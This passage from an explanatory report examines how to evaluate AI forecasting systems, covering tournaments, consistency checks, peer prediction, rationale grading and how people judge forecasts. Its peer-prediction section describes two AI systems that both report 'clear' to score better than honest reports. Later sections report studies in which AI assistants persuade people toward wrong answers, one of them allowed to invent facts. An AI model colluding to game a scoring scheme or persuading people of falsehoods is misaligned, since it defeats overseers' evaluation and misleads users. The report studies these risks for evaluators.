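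Withholding the market price can keep an AI forecaster from copying it, but only if the system can't search the web. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's written reasoning for April 2026 included a statement that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. To measure independent skill, a tester can block such sites or ask questions that no market covers.

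Dominus proposes keeping the market price but marking on the leaderboard the score of an entry that only copies it, so readers can see which entries add anything to the price. On the August figures, three quarters of the ranked entries were at or below that line. Another check is whether the average of the forecast and the price beats the price alone, as it did for the Bridgewater system in the previous section. If the forecast only copied the price, averaging the two would leave the score unchanged.

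Trading is a harder version of the same test, because nobody makes money by agreeing with the price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) treats trading profits as the sign that AI forecasters have arrived. The Hindustan Times reported that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, luck may explain part of it. In the paper's other example, the company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. A tester would want the results of every account that used such systems, including the ones that lost money.

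### What a tournament win shows

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang of Texas spent under 150 hours building the winning bot. The newspaper notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions cover only about four months. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, the company that came third in the spring Cup, compares such successes to exhibition matches.

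Many entrants also barely take part. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's bots finished 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54. Points accumulate with the number of questions answered and the time each forecast stands, so a bot that answers every question has an advantage unrelated to judgement.

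Even when every contestant answers every question, the winner of a large tournament is often not the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In the simulations, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

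A worse forecaster can beat a perfect one by luck. On 100 fair coin flips, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and its Brier scores total exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, but luck moves that total by about 1 either way, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If a hundred such people enter, about fifteen of them will finish ahead.

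This paradox affects one-on-one comparisons much less. In the same simulations, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. The paradox also weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, and Aldous admits that real forecasters, who read the same news, tend to be wrong in the same direction. Still, luck is much more likely to decide who wins in a field of hundreds than in a match between two teams chosen in advance. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one in first place, though how much better depends on how many AI systems entered.

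### Betting on a hidden common cause

A contestant can also gamble deliberately, like the forecasters in the previous section who bet on a coin's unknown bias. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of twenty suppliers will go bankrupt, and there is a 30% chance of a recession. Each supplier has a 50% chance of bankruptcy in a recession and a 5% chance otherwise. The honest forecast for each supplier is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%.

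A gambler ignores the possibility of a recession and gives each of the twenty suppliers a 5% chance of failing. This worsens the expected Brier score from 0.151 to 0.169, but the gambler still beats an honest rival whenever at most two suppliers fail, which happens about 65% of the time. A developer with two bots could enter one that assumes a recession and one that assumes none.

Metaculus tournaments in 2021 paid only the top few places, and Sempere and Lawsen complain that this gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) adds that such contests waste effort. It quotes a contestant who modelled the chance of winning each game and what rivals would probably submit, then chose a submission to beat them.

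An organiser can remove the incentive by making rewards rise in a straight line with a proper score. If there is only one prize, a lottery can award it, with each of N entrants having a chance of

1/N + c × (own score − average score of the others)

Higher scores are better, and c is small enough to keep every chance between 0 and 1. Forecasters then maximise their chance of winning by maximising their expected score, so honesty is again the best strategy, but the best forecaster will often lose the draw. The Metaculus Cup now divides its $5,000 among the human entrants in proportion to their points, which removes most of the financial reason to gamble. Coming first still brings publicity, which may be worth far more than the prize to a company selling forecasts.

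Organisers can also limit the effect of any one cause by giving related questions less weight, as Metaculus does for some questions in the bot tournament. Testers should allow for the shared cause when they calculate the margin of error. Otherwise, a single year without a recession could make the gambler's lead look statistically significant.

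## Judging forecasts before the outcome arrives

In July 2026, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections. The forecaster gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording.

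Nobody can score forecasts about 2040 until then, but anyone who wants to fund a project based on them has to judge them now. A funder has four ways to do this, though a system can do well on all four and still be wrong. The funder can check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other, compare them with other forecasters' answers, read the reasoning, or look at the system's record on questions that were answered sooner.

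### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. If the system were willing to bet at those odds, a bettor could sell it one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the supplier goes bankrupt, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect $1.10, pay out $1 either way, and keep $0.10. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and the bettor can tell without knowing anything about the supplier.

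Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind and tried them on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where each trade moves the price. If p is the forecast for an event and q is the forecast for its negation, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

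Forecasts of 60% and 50% have an inconsistency of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their inconsistency is 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to the same gap near 0% and 100%.

They tested whether consistent models were also accurate by comparing each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions based on news articles. The table shows the correlations for six of the checks and for all ten combined. A high positive number means less consistent models were also less accurate.

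| Check | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
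| Either event | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets. The negation check did not track accuracy on the news questions, where the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check and six of the other nine checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, while its forecast for both events together is 0.5. The three checks it fails are the ones that best tracked accuracy on the news questions, so a tester should prefer checks that an uninformative forecaster can't pass.

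Even the good correlations may be weak evidence about consistency itself, because a better model tends to do better on every test. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for the ten checks combined.

Making forecasts consistent does not make them accurate. A system that overestimates every supplier's risk can still be perfectly consistent. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to be more consistent, the model improved on the checks they had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. This may be because correcting an inconsistency guarantees only a small gain in accuracy. For example, if a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the total of the two Brier scores by only 0.005,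 whatever the outcome.

Newer models also pass the easy checks almost every time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests models' forecasts of live events on Kalshi. One check was whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as each team winning a basketball championship, added up to 100%. Every model listed passed more than 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest pass rate but also the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than always answering 50%. The check was easy partly because the models forecast all of an event's outcomes together, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately.

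A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. Alexander could have asked FutureSearch's system, in a new conversation, how likely colds were to halve by 2035. An answer above 7% would have shown a mistake immediately.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Without an outcome, a forecast can be scored against another forecaster's answer instead. Simply rewarding people for giving the same answer works badly, because they can do better by reporting what they expect the other person to say than what they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo but labels it "lynx" because a partner is unlikely to know the species.

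*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. Suppose two AI systems read different parts of a supplier's accounts and each reports either "warning" or "clear", but nobody outside the company can verify whether it is in trouble. Peer prediction would score each system by how well its report predicts the other's.

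1. The organiser starts from known rates. Suppose 20% of suppliers are in trouble, and a system finds a warning sign in 80% of troubled suppliers and 10% of sound ones.
2. The organiser converts each report into a forecast of the other system's report. A warning raises the chance of trouble from 20% to 67%, so the chance that the other system also found a warning sign is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 57%. A "clear" report lowers the chance of trouble to 5% and the chance of a warning from the other system to 14%.
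3. The organiser calculates the Brier score of that forecast, using the other system's actual report as the outcome.

A system that found a warning sign has an expected score of 0.25 if it reports the sign and 0.43 if it hides it (lower is better). For a system that found nothing, the expected score is 0.12 if it is honest and 0.30 if it raises a false alarm. Each system therefore gets its best expected score by being honest, provided the other is honest too.

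But the two systems can do even better if both always report "clear". Each then scores 0.02, because the organiser gave a 14% chance to a warning that never comes, while honest systems average 0.15. Neither has a reason to stop, since a lone warning would score 0.32. Even without collusion, a misleading note in the accounts can lead both systems to miss the trouble. Both then honestly report "clear" and score 0.02, and the organiser can't distinguish their shared error from two correct reports.

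Lehmann describes an experiment in which people played a simple version of this game over many rounds. They soon settled on false answers that paid more than honest ones, while a group paid a flat fee answered more truthfully. The experiment favoured the flat fee because cheating was unusually easy and honest answers took no effort.

Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know the rates in step 1. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of forecasters say a supplier will fail, but the average prediction across all forecasters was that only 15% would say so, "it will fail" earns a high score even though it is the minority view. This removes the reward for following the majority,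 but it does not correct an error that most people share. Most experiments on the method also told people that honesty would pay best without explaining how the method worked, so they mainly tested the effect of that assurance.

Reciprocal scoring is simpler and was designed for forecasts that nobody can check. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and paying each according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should try to do the same.

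They tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters' own prizes depended on real outcomes, a link to reality that is missing when two teams only predict each other.

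Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains stable, as long as they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

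Forecasters may also ignore evidence they think the other team lacks. To counter this, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI model running similar searches would not have independent chances, so they might all miss it.

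In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores for long-range risks. Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods of scoring people when the correct answer is unknown, and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Grading the written reasoning

FutureSearch's system gave several reasons for its 7% forecast: over 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of work on vaccines have failed, the project's own timetable leaves little room for trials before 2040, and people may not keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. Its last reason was that the US does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. This lowers the chance that the question will resolve Yes, but not the chance that people will catch fewer colds.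 A funder who cares about reducing colds should therefore use a somewhat higher figure than 7%. Of the four methods, only reading the rationale could have revealed this.

Yang and colleagues had an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4, score rationales in Prophet Arena with a rubric. It gave each rationale 1 to 5 points for its choice of sources, the evidence it drew from them, how it combined that evidence, how well the probability followed from its reasoning, and how it dealt with uncertainty.

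To check the AI grader, people scored the rationales for 170 events without seeing which model wrote them or what scores the grader had given. The human and AI scores differed by 0.37 to 0.44 points on average, depending on the category, and were within one point of each other over 94% of the time. But the models' average scores ranged only from 2.7 to 3.9, so a grader that gave everything a 3 or a 4 would probably also have been within a point most of the time. Agreement between people and the AI grader also doesn't show that either rewards accuracy.

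Models with better rationales tended to forecast better. Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, GPT-5 had the best average grade (3.88) and the best Brier score (0.184), and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both (2.68 and 0.219). Across the eleven models with both a grade and a Brier score, the correlation between the two is −0.87. But three weak models account for much of that correlation. Among the other eight, it is −0.61, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in ten.

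A reader with a single forecast needs to know whether a model's better rationales accompany its better forecasts, which averages for whole models can't show. One result suggests that the link may be weak. When Yang and colleagues prompted the models to explain their reasoning in more detail, the models' Brier scores hardly changed, with differences between −0.019 and +0.014. The prompt seems to have made the rationales more detailed while leaving the forecasts much the same.

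Graders also struggle to judge how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same sources and market prices for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. Both rationales included Madrid's superior quality, Al Hilal's missing top scorer and Madrid's line-up problems, but GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning and Gemini gave it 79%. A grader can check each fact, but neither rationale contains an obvious mistake that would show which forecast is better. A well-written rationale can also make a poor forecast more persuasive, as the next section explains.

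### Using short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts

FutureSearch and Preseen could point to good results on questions that resolved within months. How much those results support forecasts about 2040 depends on whether the same skill works over longer periods.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, including the chances of catastrophe by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 with their views on the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

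The more accurate forecasters did not hold consistently different views about long-range risks from the less accurate ones, so choosing the people with the best records would not have settled the disagreement about those risks. Short-range skill may still be useful over long periods, because nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. The test was also weak, since 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

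The tournament also showed how forecasters can do well on short-term questions without much insight. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

Small mistakes about the chance of change add up over longer periods. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, but a forecaster puts it at 1%. On a one-year question, the mistake worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02² = 0.0004, which no realistic test could detect. Over 14 years, the true chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁴ = 35%, and the forecaster says 1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%. The mistake then worsens the expected score by about 0.047, more than a hundred times as much. Two forecasters can thus have nearly identical short-range records and still disagree widely about 2040.

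Alexander faced this problem with a second question, about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems forecast well. Alexander also argued that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the future of AI, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems' advice the first time it was unwelcome.

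The tournament supports part of this argument. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. But these questions were about what AI could do. A treaty depends on two governments, so experts who were more accurate about AI progress may have no advantage in predicting one.

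If distance and novelty are reasons to distrust the treaty forecasts, they are also reasons to distrust the forecasts about colds. Alexander had called the match between the answers about colds "not bad", though he noted that the matter would not be settled until 2040. A user can guard against this inconsistency by deciding which questions a system is good for before seeing its answers.

Someone who distrusts a forecast can also still give it some weight. Suppose Alexander would have said 10% without the systems and thought there was an even chance that their 1% was well founded. His combined estimate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, a little more than half his original 10%.

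### What agreement between systems shows

The forecasts for halving colds are close together, at 7%, 8.8% and 5 to 10%. This agreement makes some mistakes less likely, such as one system misreading a web page or making an arithmetic error, but it protects much less against mistakes that all the forecasters share.

Suppose two systems agree 90% of the time when their answer is about right. If they agree only 10% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by nine. But if they have read the same articles and agree 80% of the time even when wrong, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The two systems may have had more in common than the articles they read. Alexander explains that such products are usually a leading company's model with extra tools and instructions, so two companies can use the same model.

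Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. If every event had a true chance of 20% or 80%, and two systems each missed that chance by 20 points, up or down, independently of each other, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80.

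All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they share mistakes. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of luck. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set, where random errors would have matched a third of the time, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found shared errors when small models estimated quantities. Combining 15 models would have reduced their bias by a factor of 3.87 if their biases had been independent, but on two sets of questions the reduction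 was by factors of only 1.00 and 1.04.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of AI graders can add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.2. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For these ten judges it gives about 3.5, even when all of them agree. Using different model families or styles of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

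The human superforecaster's answer probably adds more than a third AI system's would have, although people and AI systems read many of the same sources. Low forecasts are also easy to match, since many people would give an ambitious medical project a 2% to 15% chance without any research. Forecasts that look close may still differ enough to affect a decision. The treaty forecasts of 1% and 2.2% differ by just over one percentage point, but someone who values a project by its chance of success would value the treaty more than twice as highly using Preseen's number.

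Disagreement between AI systems is often more useful than agreement, because at least one system must be wrong and their rationales may show why. When they agree, a tester can ask them to forecast earlier milestones. Suppose a system gives a 25% chance that a treatment to prevent colds will pass a large clinical trial by 2032. It also gives a 25% chance that colds will halve by 2040 if the treatment passes, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01), so the forecasts are consistent if the system's direct forecast is also 7%. By 2032 the tester can score the milestone, and barring other important news, the forecast for 2040 should have moved close to 25% or 1%. One milestone is weak evidence about the system, but a hundred long-range questions with several milestones each would begin to provide a track record years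 before 2040.

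## How people judge forecasts by eye

Most people who read a forecast never calculate a score for it. They look at the number, the wording and perhaps the rationale, and may later remember whether the forecast seemed right. These impressions often disagree with proper scores, and some of these disagreements are systematic. Most experiments on this tested students or paid online volunteers, often with invented elections and football games, so they are better evidence about quick judgements than about the judgements of professional analysts.

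### The right winner or the closest margin

Researchers showed 164 people two forecasts of an election. Pundit A had predicted that Smith would win by 9 points, and Pundit B that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3, so A picked the right winner but was off by 6 points, while B was off by only 4. People still rated A's forecast higher, by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. The researchers found the same preference across fifteen studies.

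One objection is that the winner may matter more than the margin, since an election decides who governs and a narrow win counts as much as a landslide. A proper score can even rank A above B, as the public does. Suppose both pundits' predicted margins have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 points. A's forecast then implies a 93% chance that Smith wins, and B's implies 43%. A's Brier score for the winner is 0.004 and B's is 0.32, so B did better only on the margin.

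People also consider what is at stake when they judge forecasts. In another of the studies, 443 people compared two fans' forecasts of a game. One fan predicted that the Wildcats would lead by 10 and the other that the Bulldogs would lead by 3. The Wildcats led by 2. People's preference for the fan who had named the right team was weaker when the forecasts were about the half-time score, where being ahead matters less.

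The preference is harder to defend as a way to decide whom to trust next time. The researchers ran a simulated tournament with professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the winner of the next game than those who had come closer to the margin. The difference is small, but picking the winner was the worse sign of skill.

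In another study, people learned that there had been a 60% chance of rain, which would have kept many of one candidate's supporters at home, but that it had stayed dry. They still preferred the forecaster who had correctly picked that candidate, although luck had largely decided the result. A critic replied that people apparently did not know whether either forecaster had taken the weather into account, so they may have been giving credit for more than luck.

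People who judge a model by counting its right answers can also choose the less useful one. Naborn and Perfecto (2022), in *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?*, offered 278 people a prediction from either a model with 50% accuracy or one with 30%, and 78% chose the 50% model. When a question has only two possible answers, that model is no better than a coin toss, while someone who does the opposite of what the 30% model predicts will be right 70% of the time.

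### How much worse is a bigger error?

Many forecasts are single numbers, such as a temperature or a delivery date. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of such forecasts and proposes that people care a lot about the difference between exactly right and slightly wrong, and less and less about each further unit of error.

In one study, about 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. They rated how happy they would be with each possible result on a nine-point scale. Being wrong by one petal lowered their rating by 2.3 points compared with being exactly right, and each further petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95. Another group of about 250 rated the possible results of a bet on the roll of a die. The first unit of error lowered their rating by 5.25 points, and each further unit lowered it by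 at most 0.2. This pattern is reasonable for a die, because someone who bets on 1 loses just as badly with a 2 as with a 6.

Dietvorst describes these attitudes with a penalty of e^α, where e is the size of the error. If α is 2, the penalty is the squared error, which many statistical models minimise. If α is below 1, each extra unit of error matters less than the one before. The value of α affects how Brooks and Doswell's two temperature forecasters from the first section compare, since one made ten small errors and the other made a single large one.

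| α | Total penalty for ten errors of 1 degree | Total penalty for one error of 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 |

Dietvorst's results suggest that many people would prefer the forecaster with the single large error.

The same attitude affects which number people prefer as a forecast. A further 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, and then predicted the number for the next flower. Across the 35 flowers, the average was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. Predicting 3.2 minimises the expected squared error, while 5 is most likely to be exactly right, and 68% of people gave an answer within half a petal of 5. When another group chose between three models that predicted 3.2, 4 and 5, 61% chose the model that predicted 5 and 13% chose the one that predicted 3.2. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, because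 in two similar studies, people who did better on a short test of number skills were more likely to predict the most common outcome.

People still had this preference when money was involved. In four experiments with about 500 people each, participants saw practice predictions from two models and then chose one to determine their bonus. They tended to prefer models built to be exactly right more often, even if those models made larger errors.

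An AI system that reports averages can therefore look worse than it is. Suppose nine deliveries in ten arrive on time and the tenth is 20 days late. The average delay is 2 days, so a system that always forecasts 2 days is never right. A system that always forecasts no delay is right 90% of the time but never predicts the late delivery. The manufacturer would be better off with a forecast that gives a 10% chance of a long delay.

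### The same forecast in different words

A 30% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt is the same forecast as a 70% chance that it will survive, and the two have the same Brier score whatever happens. But people tend to judge a forecast by the event it names, so the two versions can make different impressions.

Before an event, people think better of forecasters who give higher probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) describes research by Bagchi and Ince, who compared reactions to forecasts such as a 70% or a 30% chance that a team would win. People thought the forecaster who gave the higher number was more confident, was more trustworthy and had done a deeper analysis, and they judged the prediction more accurate. Yet a forecaster who gives a team a 30% chance is as sure about the game as one who gives it 70%, because the first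 is 70% sure that the other team will win.

Once people know the outcome, they rate a forecast as more accurate if it gave the chance of that outcome rather than the chance of the alternative. In one experiment, 112 Americans read about a student's forecast of a football game between universities A and B. Some read that A had a 70% chance of winning and others that B had a 30% chance. B won, so the Brier score was 0.49 in both cases. Among those who read A's chance, 52% called the forecast wrong, compared with 21% of those who read B's. The two groups' average accuracy ratings were 3.3 and 4.9 on a nine-point scale, a gap of almost one standard deviation.

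The same researcher tested 75 people in Beijing and found a gap in ratings about as large. In an election version with 133 people, the average rating was 2.4 for a forecast that gave the loser an 80% chance and 4.3 for one that gave the winner a 20% chance.

A forecaster can benefit from both effects by always naming the likelier outcome. In January, "a 70% chance that the supplier will survive" sounds better informed than "a 30% chance that it will go bankrupt". If such forecasts are well calibrated, the first wording will also look right about seven times out of ten. A manager who compares two AI systems by eye should therefore reword their forecasts to name the same outcome. The danger grows when such impressions are used as rewards in training, which the next section covers.

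### The pull of confidence

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of expertise. The habit works when people who know more are also more confident, but it favours people who exaggerate their confidence. In the earlier test on ten deliveries, a reader who relied on confidence would have preferred the overconfident System C to System A.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. This is probably because reflective people consider how much anyone could know. They might doubt a 99% forecast about a close election, but not one about the time of tomorrow's high tide.

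Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe earlier research as mixed on whether people are more or less likely to follow an estimate that comes with a confidence interval.

In four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, Van Zant (2021), *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found that advisers displayed overconfidence to promote themselves even when other people punished it. The amount of overconfident advice is therefore poor evidence that it impresses people.

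### What explanations add to an AI's prediction

An explanation might help people decide when to trust an AI's forecast. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Each person made 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

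The explanations made no detectable difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Relying more on an AI that is usually right should make people more accurate. If the explanations had made people follow both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. A further analysis suggests there was no clear gain because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations therefore seem to have made people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

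One-sided arguments can change people's judgments even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. The average rating of a wrong answer rose by nearly half a point when GPT-4o argued for it, and the average rating of the right answer fell by more than a point when GPT-4o argued against it.

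### AI persuaders against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money by persuading others. In the main experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz that included forecasting questions, and they earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with Claude or a human persuader, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

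| Quiz takers' situation | Followed the persuader | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 70% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 89% | 82% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 85% | 78% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 46% | 55% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 35% | 62% |

Claude was more persuasive than people, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. Part of its advantage may come from confident language. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In a statistical model, these words accounted for about a fifth of Claude's lead, but the model only counted words, and the counts may reflect other features of Claude's style. DeepSeek's v3 model used such words even more often but was less persuasive than Claude overall.

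Claude's lead also shrank with experience. It began at about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about one point with each later one. The drop was sharpest after Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% sure of the right one. People then followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. There was no significant drop after the same experience with a human persuader.

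### Trust in an assistant that is often wrong

Quiz takers could sometimes tell when Claude was wrong because they knew the answer, but people who ask an AI system about next year usually don't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have no way to check, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their questions were about science, logic and probability rather than the future, but the experiments separate how accurate an adviser has been from whether anyone has found out, two things that forecasting usually mixes together.

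Each student first answered 30 two-choice questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how many switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion.

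| Students and final question | Learned the answers? | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students, confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

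Students who were told the correct answers trusted the good assistant much more than the bad one. Among students who weren't told, the assistant's record made no significant difference to their trust. In that second group, 48% of students gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of, because of an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row.

In the second experiment, students with the bad assistant rated it as mistaken more often than those with the good one did, but they followed it just as readily. Conversation also made the assistant more persuasive. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of the students who chatted with it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer.

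These figures probably overstate the danger of ordinary AI advice, because Jones and colleagues told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. The effect of feedback is more likely to apply to forecasts. Someone who reads a forecast in January about an event in December can't learn the outcome until then, and meanwhile is in the same position as the students who never learned the answers.

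### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

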